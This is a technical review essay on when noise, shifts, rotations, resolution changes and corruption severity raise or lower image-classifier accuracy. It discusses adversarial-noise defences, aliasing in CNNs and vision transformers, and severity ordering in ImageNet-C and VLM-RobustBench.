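With input noise, however, a constant perturbation can raise accuracy at least as much as a random one. Accuracy under noise is an average over all possible noise vectors, so there must be at least one vector that, when added to every input, gives accuracy no lower than that average. Abdolazimi and colleagues similarly report that, for detectors, the noise that minimises the probability of error is constant. Finding a good constant may require labelled examples, which is one reason to try random noise instead.

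### A perceptron with a displaced threshold

Bates, Blyuss and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of noise in intelligent cellular decision making*, studied stochastic resonance in a model of a gene circuit and in a perceptron, a simple linear classifier. The perceptron adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. They tested it as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 sets of inputs, each value uniformly random between 0 and 1.
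2. Label each set with the perceptron's output at a threshold of 1.
3. Move the threshold to 1.3, add Gaussian noise to the inputs and classify them again.
4. Record how often the new output matches the label.

Accuracy rose as noise increased, peaked at an intermediate level, and then fell. Noise can correct errors here because moving the threshold from 1 to 1.3 gives the wrong output for every sum between those values, and these sums all lie within 0.3 of the new threshold. With the threshold left at 1, the perceptron makes no errors without noise, so noise could only lower accuracy.

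The gain from noise can be small. Bates and colleagues used two inputs with weights of 0.7 in a related learning experiment. For these weights, their formula gives 84.7 per cent accuracy without noise and a peak of about 86.8 per cent when the noise on each input has a standard deviation of about 0.2. Adding a constant 0.3 to the sum would restore 100 per cent accuracy.

The displaced threshold also outperformed the original once the noise variance exceeded 0.1. This can happen when most sums lie below the threshold, because noise then moves more of them above it than below it. A threshold that is correct for clean inputs may therefore be a poor choice for noisy ones.

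### Digits with too little contrast

In an experiment posted in 2025, Ludwig (2019) looked for stochastic resonance in an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, with 20 hidden units. The network learned to classify MNIST digits and an eleventh class of black images labelled "no signal". Ludwig trained it without dimmed or noisy images.

At full contrast, accuracy was around 95 per cent. When Ludwig multiplied the test images by factors such as 0.2 or 0.15, the network usually answered "no signal", which was an error, so accuracy fell below one half. With noise added, the network usually recognised that a digit was present, and accuracy partly recovered. The tests included noise of up to 0.05 at 20 per cent contrast and up to 0.075 at 15 per cent contrast. Averaged over five trained networks, accuracy showed the typical peak as noise increased, and dimmer images needed more noise.

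The noise may have helped by brightening the image rather than by being random. Ludwig drew uniform noise from zero upwards and replaced negative Gaussian values with zero, so both kinds made the image brighter. Uniform noise between 0 and 0.075 adds an average of 0.0375 to each pixel, a quarter of the brightness of a white stroke at 15 per cent contrast. Ludwig attributes the slightly higher optimal level for Gaussian noise to its smaller average value, which fits the brightness explanation. Adding a constant 0.0375 to each pixel instead of noise would help to separate the two explanations.

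Removing the "no signal" class eliminated the benefit of noise and gave better accuracy than adding noise had. The extra class therefore supplied the threshold that the dimmed digits failed to cross. Recurrence was unnecessary, because a network that received the image once did at least as well as one that received it repeatedly with fresh noise.

### Noise as a remedy for attacked images

An attack that stops as soon as the prediction changes also produces images that are barely misclassified. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) attacked images with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, both tuned to keep the perturbations small. The attacker didn't know that the defender would alter the images afterwards.

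The adversarial attacks reduced accuracy to 0 per cent. Adding noise raised it to about 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 70 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 93.6 and 76.1 per cent on untouched images. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate noise level. Dziedzic and Krishnan compared Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise with three kinds of image compression at equal L2 size, and found that all six gave similar accuracy curves.

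The same noise lowered accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images. With pixel values from 0 to 1, uniform noise of up to 0.03 in either direction reduced it from 93.6 to 92.6 per cent, and noise of up to 0.1 reduced it to 70.7 per cent.

If the boundary were flat or the correct region convex, random noise could return at most half of the misclassified inputs to the correct class. On CIFAR-10, the noise brought accuracy back to about nine tenths of its original level, so many attacked images must lie in narrow pockets or sharp corners of the wrong region, with the correct class on most sides. Dziedzic and Krishnan's curvature measurements are consistent with this, since the largest second derivatives of the class scores were on average ten times higher at attacked images than at the originals.

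They also traced the effect on a single ImageNet image by making 100 predictions at each noise level. As the noise grew, the predictions moved from the attacker's class to the original class and then to unrelated ones. The "recovery window" is the range of noise levels that returns the original class. Larger attack perturbations, still imperceptible to people, narrowed the window and eventually closed it.

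### Stronger and better-informed attacks

An attacker who expects noise can do far more damage. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested an attacker who assumed that the defender used Laplace noise and took one step to adapt to it. The attacker's images reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network defended with Gaussian noise to 23.8 per cent. With unlimited steps, the attacker reduced the accuracy of noise-defended networks to zero.

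Athalye and colleagues had already developed a general attack on random defences, called expectation over transformation. It averages the model's gradient over many random draws to find a step that works on average across them. They used it on a defence that randomly resized and padded ImageNet images. Accuracy was 32.8 per cent under the designers' strongest attack but zero under expectation over transformation, even when the attack had to succeed in all ten random trials.

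Later work reached similar conclusions about random defences in general. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concluded that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason to include it. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) found that most defences that randomly transform the input are not random enough to withstand even standard PGD.

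Noise helped more when the network had trained with it. Dziedzic and Krishnan added noise before every convolutional layer and combined it with adversarial training. The resulting network resisted adaptive attacks better than one that used adversarial training alone. They also found that noisy layers randomise the gradients, so some of the advantage may come from gradient masking.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "stochastic resonance" for a defence that adds no noise. The defence shifts the image by a few pixels in many ways, realigns the network's resulting internal features and averages them. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 46.4 to 55.2 per cent, or to 52.4 per cent when the attacker knew every shift. Accuracy on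 unattacked images barely changed.

Noise can also fail against an attacker who doesn't know about it, if the attack pushes the image far enough past the boundary. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) tested CLIP, which classifies an image by finding the class name that matches it best. After they attacked images from 16 datasets with ten-step PGD at a budget of 1/255, adding uniform noise of up to 4/255 raised average accuracy only from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent.

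PGD continues to raise the loss after the prediction has changed, so the attacked images were probably not close to the decision boundary. Xing and colleagues found that small noise moved CLIP's internal representation of attacked images less than that of untouched ones, which they call "false stability". Dziedzic and Krishnan had found attacked images unusually unstable. The results probably differ because Dziedzic and Krishnan's attacks kept perturbations small, which left images near the boundary.

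Xing and colleagues got much better results by choosing the direction of the perturbation instead of using random noise. Their "counterattack", also limited to 4/255, moves the representation as far as possible from its starting point. It raised average accuracy to 39.2 per cent. But Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, found that this defence was fragile too. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, its accuracy fell from 78.8 per cent under a one-step attack to 26.3 per cent under a 100-step attack with four times the budget.

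### Tests on ordinary images

The gains from input noise began with inputs that the model already handled badly, whether because of a displaced threshold, low contrast or an attack. Ordinary images are a useful test of whether noise helps without such damage. Xing and colleagues included one as a baseline, adding uniform noise of up to 4/255 to unattacked images. These are some of CLIP's results:

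| Dataset | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.59% | 53.24% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 58.50% | 59.69% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 85.66% | 86.61% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 85.12% | 81.18% |
| DTD (textures) | 40.64% | 37.96% |
| FGVCAircraft (aircraft models) | 20.10% | 19.25% |
| Average of all 16 datasets | 61.51% | 61.61% |

Random noise had no clear effect on average accuracy. Accuracy rose on five datasets and fell on eleven, and without EuroSAT the average would have fallen by about half a point.

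The 10.7-point gain on EuroSAT is much larger than the variation between runs (standard deviation 0.09 points). CLIP wasn't trained on EuroSAT's labels, so its class boundaries may be badly placed, like the perceptron's displaced threshold. Xing and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Low starting accuracy alone doesn't predict a gain from noise. CLIP started lower on textures and aircraft than on satellite images, and noise reduced its accuracy on both. On Caltech101 it gained almost one percentage point, although its starting accuracy was high. The margin example is consistent with all these results, because a model can be wrong about most of a dataset with few of its errors near the decision boundary, or right about most of it with a few errors clustered there.

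In other recent tests on ordinary inputs, noise lowered performance. *Single Pixel Image Classification using an Ultrafast Digital Light Projector* (2026) added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 to black-and-white MNIST digits, and validation accuracy fell. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) measured the quality of three models' answers about images, using models that take both images and text. Gaussian noise lowered the scores by around 10 per cent for InternVL2 and MiniGPT-4 and by less for LLaVA-v1.5.

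Noise added during training changes the model instead of the test images. *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) multiplied each CIFAR-10 training input by 1 + κZ, where Z is standard normal noise, and tested on clean images. At κ of about 0.2, a network with one hidden layer became more accurate, probably because the noise reduced overfitting. A convolutional network's accuracy stayed at about 71 per cent, and stronger noise made both networks less accurate.

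## Experiments with shifted, rotated and resized images

Shifting, rotating or resizing an image moves its pixels instead of adding something to them. The flips and upsampling used in some benchmarks for vision-language models do the same. Researchers measure these changes in pixels, degrees or scale because norms describe them badly. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) points out that images that look alike can be far apart in a norm, although images that are close in a norm do look alike.

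In an image of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, a one-pixel shift turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. For a 32 by 32 colour image, this change has an L2 size of about 55, the largest possible. A two-pixel shift, with wraparound at the edge, has size zero because it reproduces the original. Photographs change less, but their edges can still add substantially to the L2 size. If a greyscale image 224 pixels high is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge between them by one pixel gives an L2 size of about 15. Resizing changes the number of pixels, so no norm applies to it.

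Images shifted by one, two and three pixels don't generally lie on a straight line in input space, so the star-shape theorem doesn't cover them. The nested-sets argument still applies, so worst-case accuracy can't rise as the largest allowed shift grows.

### Shifts and the downsampling step

Shifting an image by one pixel can change a convolutional network's prediction, even though convolutional layers apply the same filter everywhere. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. They cut a random square from each image and resized it to the network's input size, then did the same with the square moved diagonally by one pixel. The prediction changed for 6 per cent of images in one version of ResNet-50 and for 14 per cent in another. When they shrank the images and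 placed them on a black background, a one-pixel shift changed 20 and 29 per cent of predictions. These figures include changes from a wrong class to the right one or to another wrong one, so accuracy may have fallen much less.

The cause is downsampling, where a layer keeps only some of its values to make the later layers smaller. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a one-dimensional example with the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. A max-pooling layer divides it into pairs and keeps the larger number of each pair. The table extends the example to longer shifts, with wraparound:

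| Shift to the left | Signal | Output | Sum of output | L2 size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 4 | 2 |

Shifting the input by one pixel changes the output completely, while shifting it by two pixels produces the original output moved by one place. If the classifier adds up the outputs and compares the sum with 3, its prediction is right with no shift, wrong with a one-pixel shift and right with a two-pixel shift. The two-pixel shift does less harm even though it is larger in pixels and in L2 norm.

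Each additional layer that halves the resolution doubles how far the image must shift before the output is the same again, so five such layers require a shift of 32 pixels. Azulay and Weiss put InceptionResNetV2's combined downsampling factor at 60 in each dimension, so the architecture guarantees an unchanged result for only one in 3,600 shifts.

Zhang found this pattern inside a VGG network on CIFAR-10. After the first pooling layer, only even shifts moved the internal features without altering them, and the period doubled at each later pooling layer. Because the network has five pooling layers and the images are 32 pixels wide, the final prediction is sure to recover only when the image has wrapped all the way round to its starting position. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but it couldn't have shown accuracy recovering at an intermediate shift.

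### Blurring before downsampling

When a signal is downsampled, detail too fine for the smaller grid turns into a false coarse pattern that depends on where the grid falls. This is called aliasing, and the textbook remedy is to blur the signal before downsampling it.

Zhang splits max-pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second value, and adds a blur between the two. In the example, the maxima are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The blur averages each maximum with its two neighbours, using weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. After every second value is discarded, the output is 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original signal and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the signal shifted by one. Both outputs sum to 3, whereas without the blur they sum to 2 and 4.

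On ImageNet, Zhang measured consistency, the share of cases in which two random shifts of the same image receive the same class. The figures with blur are for the widest of three filters:

| Network | Consistency without blur | Consistency with blur | Accuracy without blur | Accuracy with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| VGG16 | 88.5% | 90.2% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
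| ResNet-50 | 89.2% | 91.3% | 76.2% | 77.0% |

The effect was larger on CIFAR-10 when the network had trained without shifted images. Random shifts lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 91.6 to 87.4 per cent, whereas a network with an even wider blur scored 93.0 per cent whether or not the images were shifted.

Azulay and Weiss found that blurring only partly solves the problem. When they placed small images on a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15 per cent of predictions by networks that used blurring. They explain that later layers can undo the benefit. Suppose blurring and downsampling turn a single spike into 0, 4, 4, 0, and the same spike shifted by one into 1, 6, 1, 0. Both sum to 8, but if the next layer passes on only values above 5, the sums become 0 and 6.

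They also asked why training, which includes randomly positioned crops, doesn't teach networks to ignore shifts. Networks seem to learn this only for pictures like those in the training set, where photographers have usually centred the subject and filled the frame. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the prediction for the most typical test images, but it did so nearly 30 per cent of the time for the least typical.

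Some network designs prevent certain shifts from affecting the output. Azulay and Weiss built a small CIFAR-10 network without downsampling that was perfectly shift-invariant and about as accurate as the ordinary version, but this approach requires a lot of computation for large images. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) keeps downsampling but adapts the grid to the signal, which gives perfect invariance to circular shifts without blurring.

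### Shifts in vision transformers

Vision transformers often split an image into square patches 16 pixels wide and convert each patch into a list of numbers called a token. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) notes that this is equivalent to a convolution that moves one whole patch at a time. A 16-pixel shift therefore moves each patch's contents intact to the next token, while a smaller shift groups the pixels into different patches. Even a 16-pixel shift may change the output, because many transformers also add an absolute positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the image.

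Recent transformers are still sensitive to shifts. Michaeli and Soudry tested XCiT, which combines attention with convolutional layers. A random whole-pixel shift left the prediction unchanged for 83.7 per cent of images in the smallest version and 91.4 per cent in a larger one. The larger model's accuracy fell from 82.0 to 70.9 per cent when they searched all shifts of up to six pixels in each direction for one that caused an error. A redesigned version that suppresses aliasing throughout had 81.3 per cent accuracy under the same search, but took 487 hours to train instead of 69.

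The ranking of the models also depended on the kind of shift. A plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy when the crop moved by whole pixels, but it did better than three other transformers (XCiT, Swin and CvT) when the crop moved by a fraction of a pixel.

The position of the patch grid also affects current models. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) ran two widely used vision transformers, DINOv2 and DINOv3, with the grid in its usual position and shifted by half a patch horizontally, vertically and in both directions. When the models labelled every pixel of an image, averaging the four realigned outputs raised the overlap between predicted and true regions by about 0.8 to 1.4 points. Averaging would have changed nothing if the grid position had no effect. *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares methods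 for extracting detailed features. The method that was most stable under a one-pixel shift was not the most stable under shifts of four or eight pixels.

Transformers are therefore still sensitive to small shifts and to how the image lines up with the patch grid. It is less clear whether their classification accuracy recovers when the image shifts by a whole patch, because the worst-case search only covered shifts of up to six pixels and Ercan's models labelled individual pixels instead of whole images.

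### Searching over rotations

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees together with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width. They compared several ways of choosing the angle and the two shift distances, on networks with ordinary training:

| Choice of rotation and shift | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One at random | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
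| Gradient attack, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten at random | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of a grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as one random choice of angle and shift. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks, so an attack that follows the gradient usually stops at one of them. On MNIST there were fewer peaks, but the attack had no slope to follow in large flat regions. Pixel attacks rarely get stuck like this, probably because they can move in thousands of directions.

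Exhaustive search is practical because there are only three numbers to choose, an angle and a shift in each of two directions. The grid combines 31 angles with five shifts in each direction, giving 775 combinations. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most damaging combinations, and a grid of 7,500 lowered accuracy only slightly further. The coarser grid seems to come close to the true worst case.

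When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that nothing left the frame, grid search still reduced ImageNet accuracy from 73.6 to 15.4 per cent, so lost image content at the edges doesn't explain the drop. Adversarial training against L-infinity attacks didn't reliably help, and on MNIST it lowered accuracy under grid search from 26.0 to 1.2 per cent.

The angles that caused errors often formed several separate ranges, so a network could misclassify an image at one angle and classify it correctly at a larger one. This effect is non-monotonic for individual images, though average accuracy over a dataset may still fall steadily as the angle increases.

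Randomly rotating and shifting images raised average accuracy in networks that had been trained on images altered in the same way. On ImageNet, one such network correctly classified 66.0 per cent of unaltered images and 68.6 per cent after a random rotation and shift. This is probably because almost all its training images were tilted or off-centre, with black areas at the edges, so the unaltered images were unlike most of its training images.

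### Symmetry and labels that change

A larger rotation can also reduce accuracy less than a smaller one if the object in the image is symmetric. A square tile looks the same after a 90-degree rotation, but a 45-degree rotation changes many pixels.

Digits show a similar effect at 180 degrees. Suppose a classifier recognises only upright shapes and all ten digits are equally common. At 90 degrees it may recognise almost none of them. Its accuracy rises to about 30 per cent at 180 degrees, because the digits 0, 1 and 8 look upright again. This recovery comes from the shapes of the digits, so it is a poor measure of the classifier's robustness.

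A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so its true label changes. If the evaluator keeps the original labels, a classifier that reads every rotated digit perfectly scores only 80 per cent, because its correct answers on 6s and 9s count as errors. Limiting the rotation to 30 degrees, as Engstrom and colleagues did, avoids this. At larger angles, the evaluator has to relabel the 6s and 9s or leave them out. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) uses text that has a different correct reading when inverted, and asks vision-language models to predict that reading from the upright image. Across five ways of asking, Qwen3-VL-8B was right at most about 2 per cent of the time.

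*Parabolic Positional Encoding* (Øhrstrøm, Cabral Muchacho and colleagues, 2026) treats rotation invariance as useful only for some tasks, since orientation can carry information about motion and action.

### Rotations in vision transformers

*Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) explains that transformers have no built-in protection against rotation because the positional encoding breaks the symmetry of attention. *What DINO saw* (2026) transformed images, extracted DINOv2's features, reversed the transformation on the features and used them to label each pixel. The labels' overlap with the true regions, where 1 is perfect, was 0.762 for untouched images and 0.760 after a cyclic shift, but fell to 0.456 after a quarter-turn.

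A model's image features can encode a rotation even when the model performs poorly at matching rotated images. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), a simple linear classifier using the image features of Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified which of nine angles separated two copies of a handwritten character with 83.3 per cent accuracy. The full vision-language model scored only 50.7 per cent when it had to match rotated characters.

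These results show that transformers are still sensitive to rotation, but not whether their errors still occur in separate ranges of angles. Determining that would require measuring classification accuracy at many angles.

### Accuracy that peaks above the training resolution

In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels and tested it at other resolutions. Accuracy rose from 65.4 per cent at 128 pixels to 77.0 per cent at the training resolution of 224, peaked at 78.4 per cent at 288, and fell to 76.6 per cent at 448.

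They attribute this mainly to the apparent size of objects. During training, the standard procedure picks a random region covering between 8 and 100 per cent of the image and resizes it to 224 pixels, which enlarges whatever it contains. During testing, it resizes the whole image to about 256 pixels and keeps the central 224. On average, an object therefore appears about 0.8 times as large in testing as in training. Dividing 224 by 0.8 gives 280, close to the observed peak.

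To check whether apparent object size explains the gain from a higher test resolution, Touvron and colleagues trained networks on random crops of a fixed size, without the random enlargement. The gain shrank from 1.4 points to 0.6 for a network trained at 224 pixels, and peak accuracy moved to 256 pixels. For a network trained at 128 pixels, the gain shrank only from 2.4 points to 1.6. Apparent size clearly contributes, but something else, perhaps the extra detail in larger images, must explain the rest. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) also found smaller gains at high resolutions after reducing the mismatch in object size.

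Accuracy eventually falls partly because the last layers receive values unlike those they were trained on. The network averages each final feature over a 7 by 7 grid at 224 pixels and a 14 by 14 grid at 448 pixels, and this difference changes the spread of the averages. After Touvron and colleagues retrained only the last layers at the test resolution, accuracy reached 79.0 per cent at 384 pixels.

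The curve of accuracy against resolution is also jagged. As resolution increased one pixel at a time, accuracy dropped around each multiple of 32, with a large drop just after 256. ResNet-50 downsamples by a factor of 32, so its final feature map gains a row and a column at these points. The downsampling step thus affects resized images as well as shifted ones.

Some vision transformers have the same peak. Øhrstrøm and colleagues trained otherwise similar transformers at 224 pixels with different positional encodings. Sin-cos encoding marks absolute positions, while the others depend on the relative positions of patches. Here are some of their ImageNet results, with Touvron and colleagues' ResNet-50 for comparison:

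| Model | 224 pixels | 320 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 78.3% | 77.7% | 76.6% |
| Transformer, sin-cos | 79.9% | 76.8% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Transformer, ALiBi | 80.0% | 78.4% | 77.8% | 76.6% |
| Transformer, RoPE | 80.3% | 80.9% | 80.6% | 79.7% |
| Transformer, LookHere | 80.5% | 81.4% | 81.1% | 80.4% |
| Transformer, PaPE | 80.6% | 81.6% | 81.7% | 81.6% |

The peak persists with RoPE, LookHere and PaPE but not with sin-cos or ALiBi, although the test would have missed a small peak between 224 and 320 pixels. At a higher resolution, a transformer receives more patches than it did in training, and its positional encoding affects how well it handles them. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) cites earlier work in which RoPE matched absolute encodings at the training resolution and did better above it. Apparent object size could explain the rise in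 transformers too, but confirming that would require repeating the control that Touvron and colleagues ran on ResNet-50.

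## Benchmarks of image corruption at graded severity

Benchmarks of corrupted images grade each kind of corruption in steps of severity, because fog, snow and compression have no obvious unit, unlike rotations, which are measured by angle, and shifts, which are measured in pixels. When accuracy rises from one step to the next, the cause may be the model or the choice of steps.

### How ImageNet-C sets its levels

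In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to the ImageNet validation images. Each kind has five severity levels, because real corruptions vary in intensity.

Each severity level is a set of parameters in the code, an adapted copy of which is in the software library yamle. For full-size images, Gaussian noise has standard deviations of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Contrast reduction keeps 40, 30, 20, 10 and 5 per cent of each pixel's difference from the image's average colour. This moves the image along a straight line towards a plain picture of that colour, so the star-shape theorem applies to contrast reduction but not to blur.

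Some schedules change the kind of damage as well as the amount. The saturation corruption reduces colour at levels 1 and 2 but intensifies it at levels 3 to 5. Elastic transformation includes a random stretch of the whole image, which can move its reference points by up to 10 per cent of the image's width at level 1, 20 per cent at level 2 and only 2 per cent from level 3 onwards, where local distortion dominates. A model could easily be more accurate at level 3 than at level 2 here without being robust to larger changes of any one kind.

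Saxena and colleagues question the assumption that, within a single kind of corruption, each level is harder than the last. Hendrycks and Dietterich don't assume that different corruptions in ImageNet-C are equally hard at the same level. They note that fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, and they correct for this in their ranking score, mean corruption error. That score sums the errors at all five levels, so reordering the levels wouldn't change it. The assumption that difficulty rises with each level matters more when someone treats level 5 as the hardest test or plots accuracy against severity.

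### Severity in VLM-RobustBench

*VLM-RobustBench*, from March 2026, tests the assumption on vision-language models. Saxena and colleagues evaluated 11 models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main results cover the nine models that answer directly. The paper separately reports results for the other two, which are versions of Qwen3-VL that reason at length before answering.

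Of the 49 kinds of corruption, 42 have low, mid and high severity, and seven are either on or off, such as turning the image upside down, for a total of 133 corrupted settings. Each model answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests college-level reasoning. Each set is a 20 per cent sample of the full benchmark. Removing the image altogether lowered average accuracy by 46.7 percentage points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so the models have much less accuracy to lose from image corruption on MMMU-Pro.

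For each model and each graded corruption, Saxena and colleagues compared the drops in accuracy at low, mid and high severity. They counted a monotonicity violation if the drop was larger at low severity than at mid, or larger at mid than at high. Equal drops didn't count, although a caption in their appendix describes a stricter rule under which they would. The violation rate was 30.2 per cent on MMBench and 56.1 per cent on MMMU-Pro. Nine models and 42 corruptions give 378 comparisons per benchmark, so the rates correspond to 114 and 212 violations. The rank correlation between severity and drop, which is 1 when the drop grows at each level, averaged 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

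If severity had no effect and there were no ties, the three drops would be in increasing order only one time in six, so 83 per cent of sequences would be violations. The observed rates are below this baseline on both tests, so severity predicts harm on both, though weakly on MMMU-Pro.

Severity predicts harm very well for some corruptions. Enlarging the image by factors of 1.5, 3 and 6 lowered the Qwen3-VL models' MMBench scores by 2.3, 13.1 and 28.7 points. Saxena and colleagues attribute this to resampling artefacts, which include aliasing. JPEG compression lowered the same models' scores by 0.20, 0.27 and 0.31 points. These losses also grew with each step in severity, but the total increase was only about three answers across three models.

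### Standard errors for the two tests

An accuracy p measured on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At the models' average accuracy on undamaged images, this is 1.1 points for MMBench and 2.1 for MMMU-Pro. A drop in accuracy has a smaller error, because only the changed answers matter. If a share b goes from right to wrong and a share c from wrong to right, the standard error of the drop is

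√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

Saxena and colleagues give b and c averaged over models and corruptions, which is enough to estimate the error for a typical model and corruption:

| Test and severity | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop in points | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, low | 1.79% | 1.05% | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| MMBench, mid | 3.37% | 1.49% | 1.88 | 0.75 |
| MMBench, high | 6.33% | 1.78% | 4.55 | 0.95 |
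| MMMU-Pro, low | 2.16% | 1.74% | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| MMMU-Pro, mid | 3.20% | 2.31% | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| MMMU-Pro, high | 4.47% | 2.82% | 1.65 | 1.17 |

On MMMU-Pro, the average drop in accuracy at low and mid severity is smaller than its standard error. Averaging over nine models reduces the noise less than averaging nine independent results would, because all nine models answer the same questions and are likely to share some of the same random error.

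Errors of this size can produce many violations even when harm always rises with severity. Suppose a corruption truly lowers accuracy by 0, 0.5 and 1 point at the three levels, and the measured accuracies have independent normal errors. If the difference between neighbouring levels has a standard error of 0.6 points, 40 per cent of such sequences will show a violation, rising to 55 per cent if the standard error is 0.9 points. The MMMU-Pro rate of 56.1 per cent is therefore about what would be expected from small, correctly ordered effects and a short test. Even at high severity, half of the 378 MMMU-Pro combinations of model and corruption lost no more than one point.

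Saxena and colleagues, by contrast, write that their corruptions are deterministic given fixed seeds, so the violations reflect "true model behavior rather than sampling variance". The seed for each image depends only on its place in the dataset, so every model receives the same corrupted images, and a model that answers deterministically will give the same answers on a repeat run.

Fixed seeds stop the corruption from varying between runs, but the results still depend on which 869 and 532 questions happened to be sampled. Another sample would include different questions on which the models' answers are unstable. Even if the goal is only to estimate accuracy on the full benchmarks of 4,329 and 2,658 questions, the standard errors shrink by just a tenth.

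The violation count also ignores the size of each violation. Solarising an image inverts every pixel above a brightness threshold, and a lower threshold inverts more of them. It lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by 4.5 points at low severity and 4.1 at mid severity, a difference of three or four questions. This violation counts the same as a difference of 25 questions.

### Glass blur

Glass blur imitates a view through frosted glass. It is the clearest reversal in the benchmark, with these average drops on MMBench:

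| Model family | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (three models) | 7.0 points | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| InternVL3.5 (three models) | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 3 (one model) | 10.7 | 8.2 | 5.5 |

The two Molmo2 models also lost less at high severity than at low, 6.1 points against 6.9.

For Qwen3-VL, the fall from 7.0 to 4.1 points is about 25 questions per model. If a tenth of the answers change between low and high severity, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 points and the fall is 2.7 standard errors. That alone doesn't rule out sampling error, since the share of changed answers is a guess and glass blur stands out among 42 corruptions. But sampling error is a poor explanation for the same pattern appearing on MMMU-Pro, which has entirely different questions. All nine models lost more there at low severity than at mid, on average 5.5 points against 4.0.

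A later version of the benchmark by Saxena and colleagues, presented at ICML 2026, covers 15 models, including the proprietary GPT-5.4-mini. Low-severity glass blur still lowers MMBench scores by about 8 points on average.

So the reversal is very probably real, but "high" may not mean more damage. In the ImageNet-C code, glass blur has three steps:

1. Blur the image with a Gaussian filter of width σ.
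2. Swap each pixel with a random one nearby, up to a maximum distance, and repeat this for a set number of passes.
3. Blur the image again with the same σ.

The copy in yamle has these settings for full-size images:

| Severity | σ | Maximum swap distance | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |

Even in the original scale, the parameters do not all increase together. The number of passes falls from level 1 to level 2 and again from level 3 to level 4. In the version for images of 32 pixels or less, σ falls instead, from 0.4 at level 3 to 0.25 at level 4.

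*VLM-RobustBench* sets its own levels. Its parameter list gives σ as 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 but omits the swap distance and the number of passes. If those two stay constant, raising σ strengthens the blur but weakens the scrambling. The final blur leaves 64 per cent of the strength of independent pixel noise at σ = 0.5, 31 per cent at 0.9 and 22 per cent at 1.3. Swapped pixels aren't quite independent noise, but the first blur also weakens the scrambling, because it makes neighbouring pixels more alike before they are swapped.

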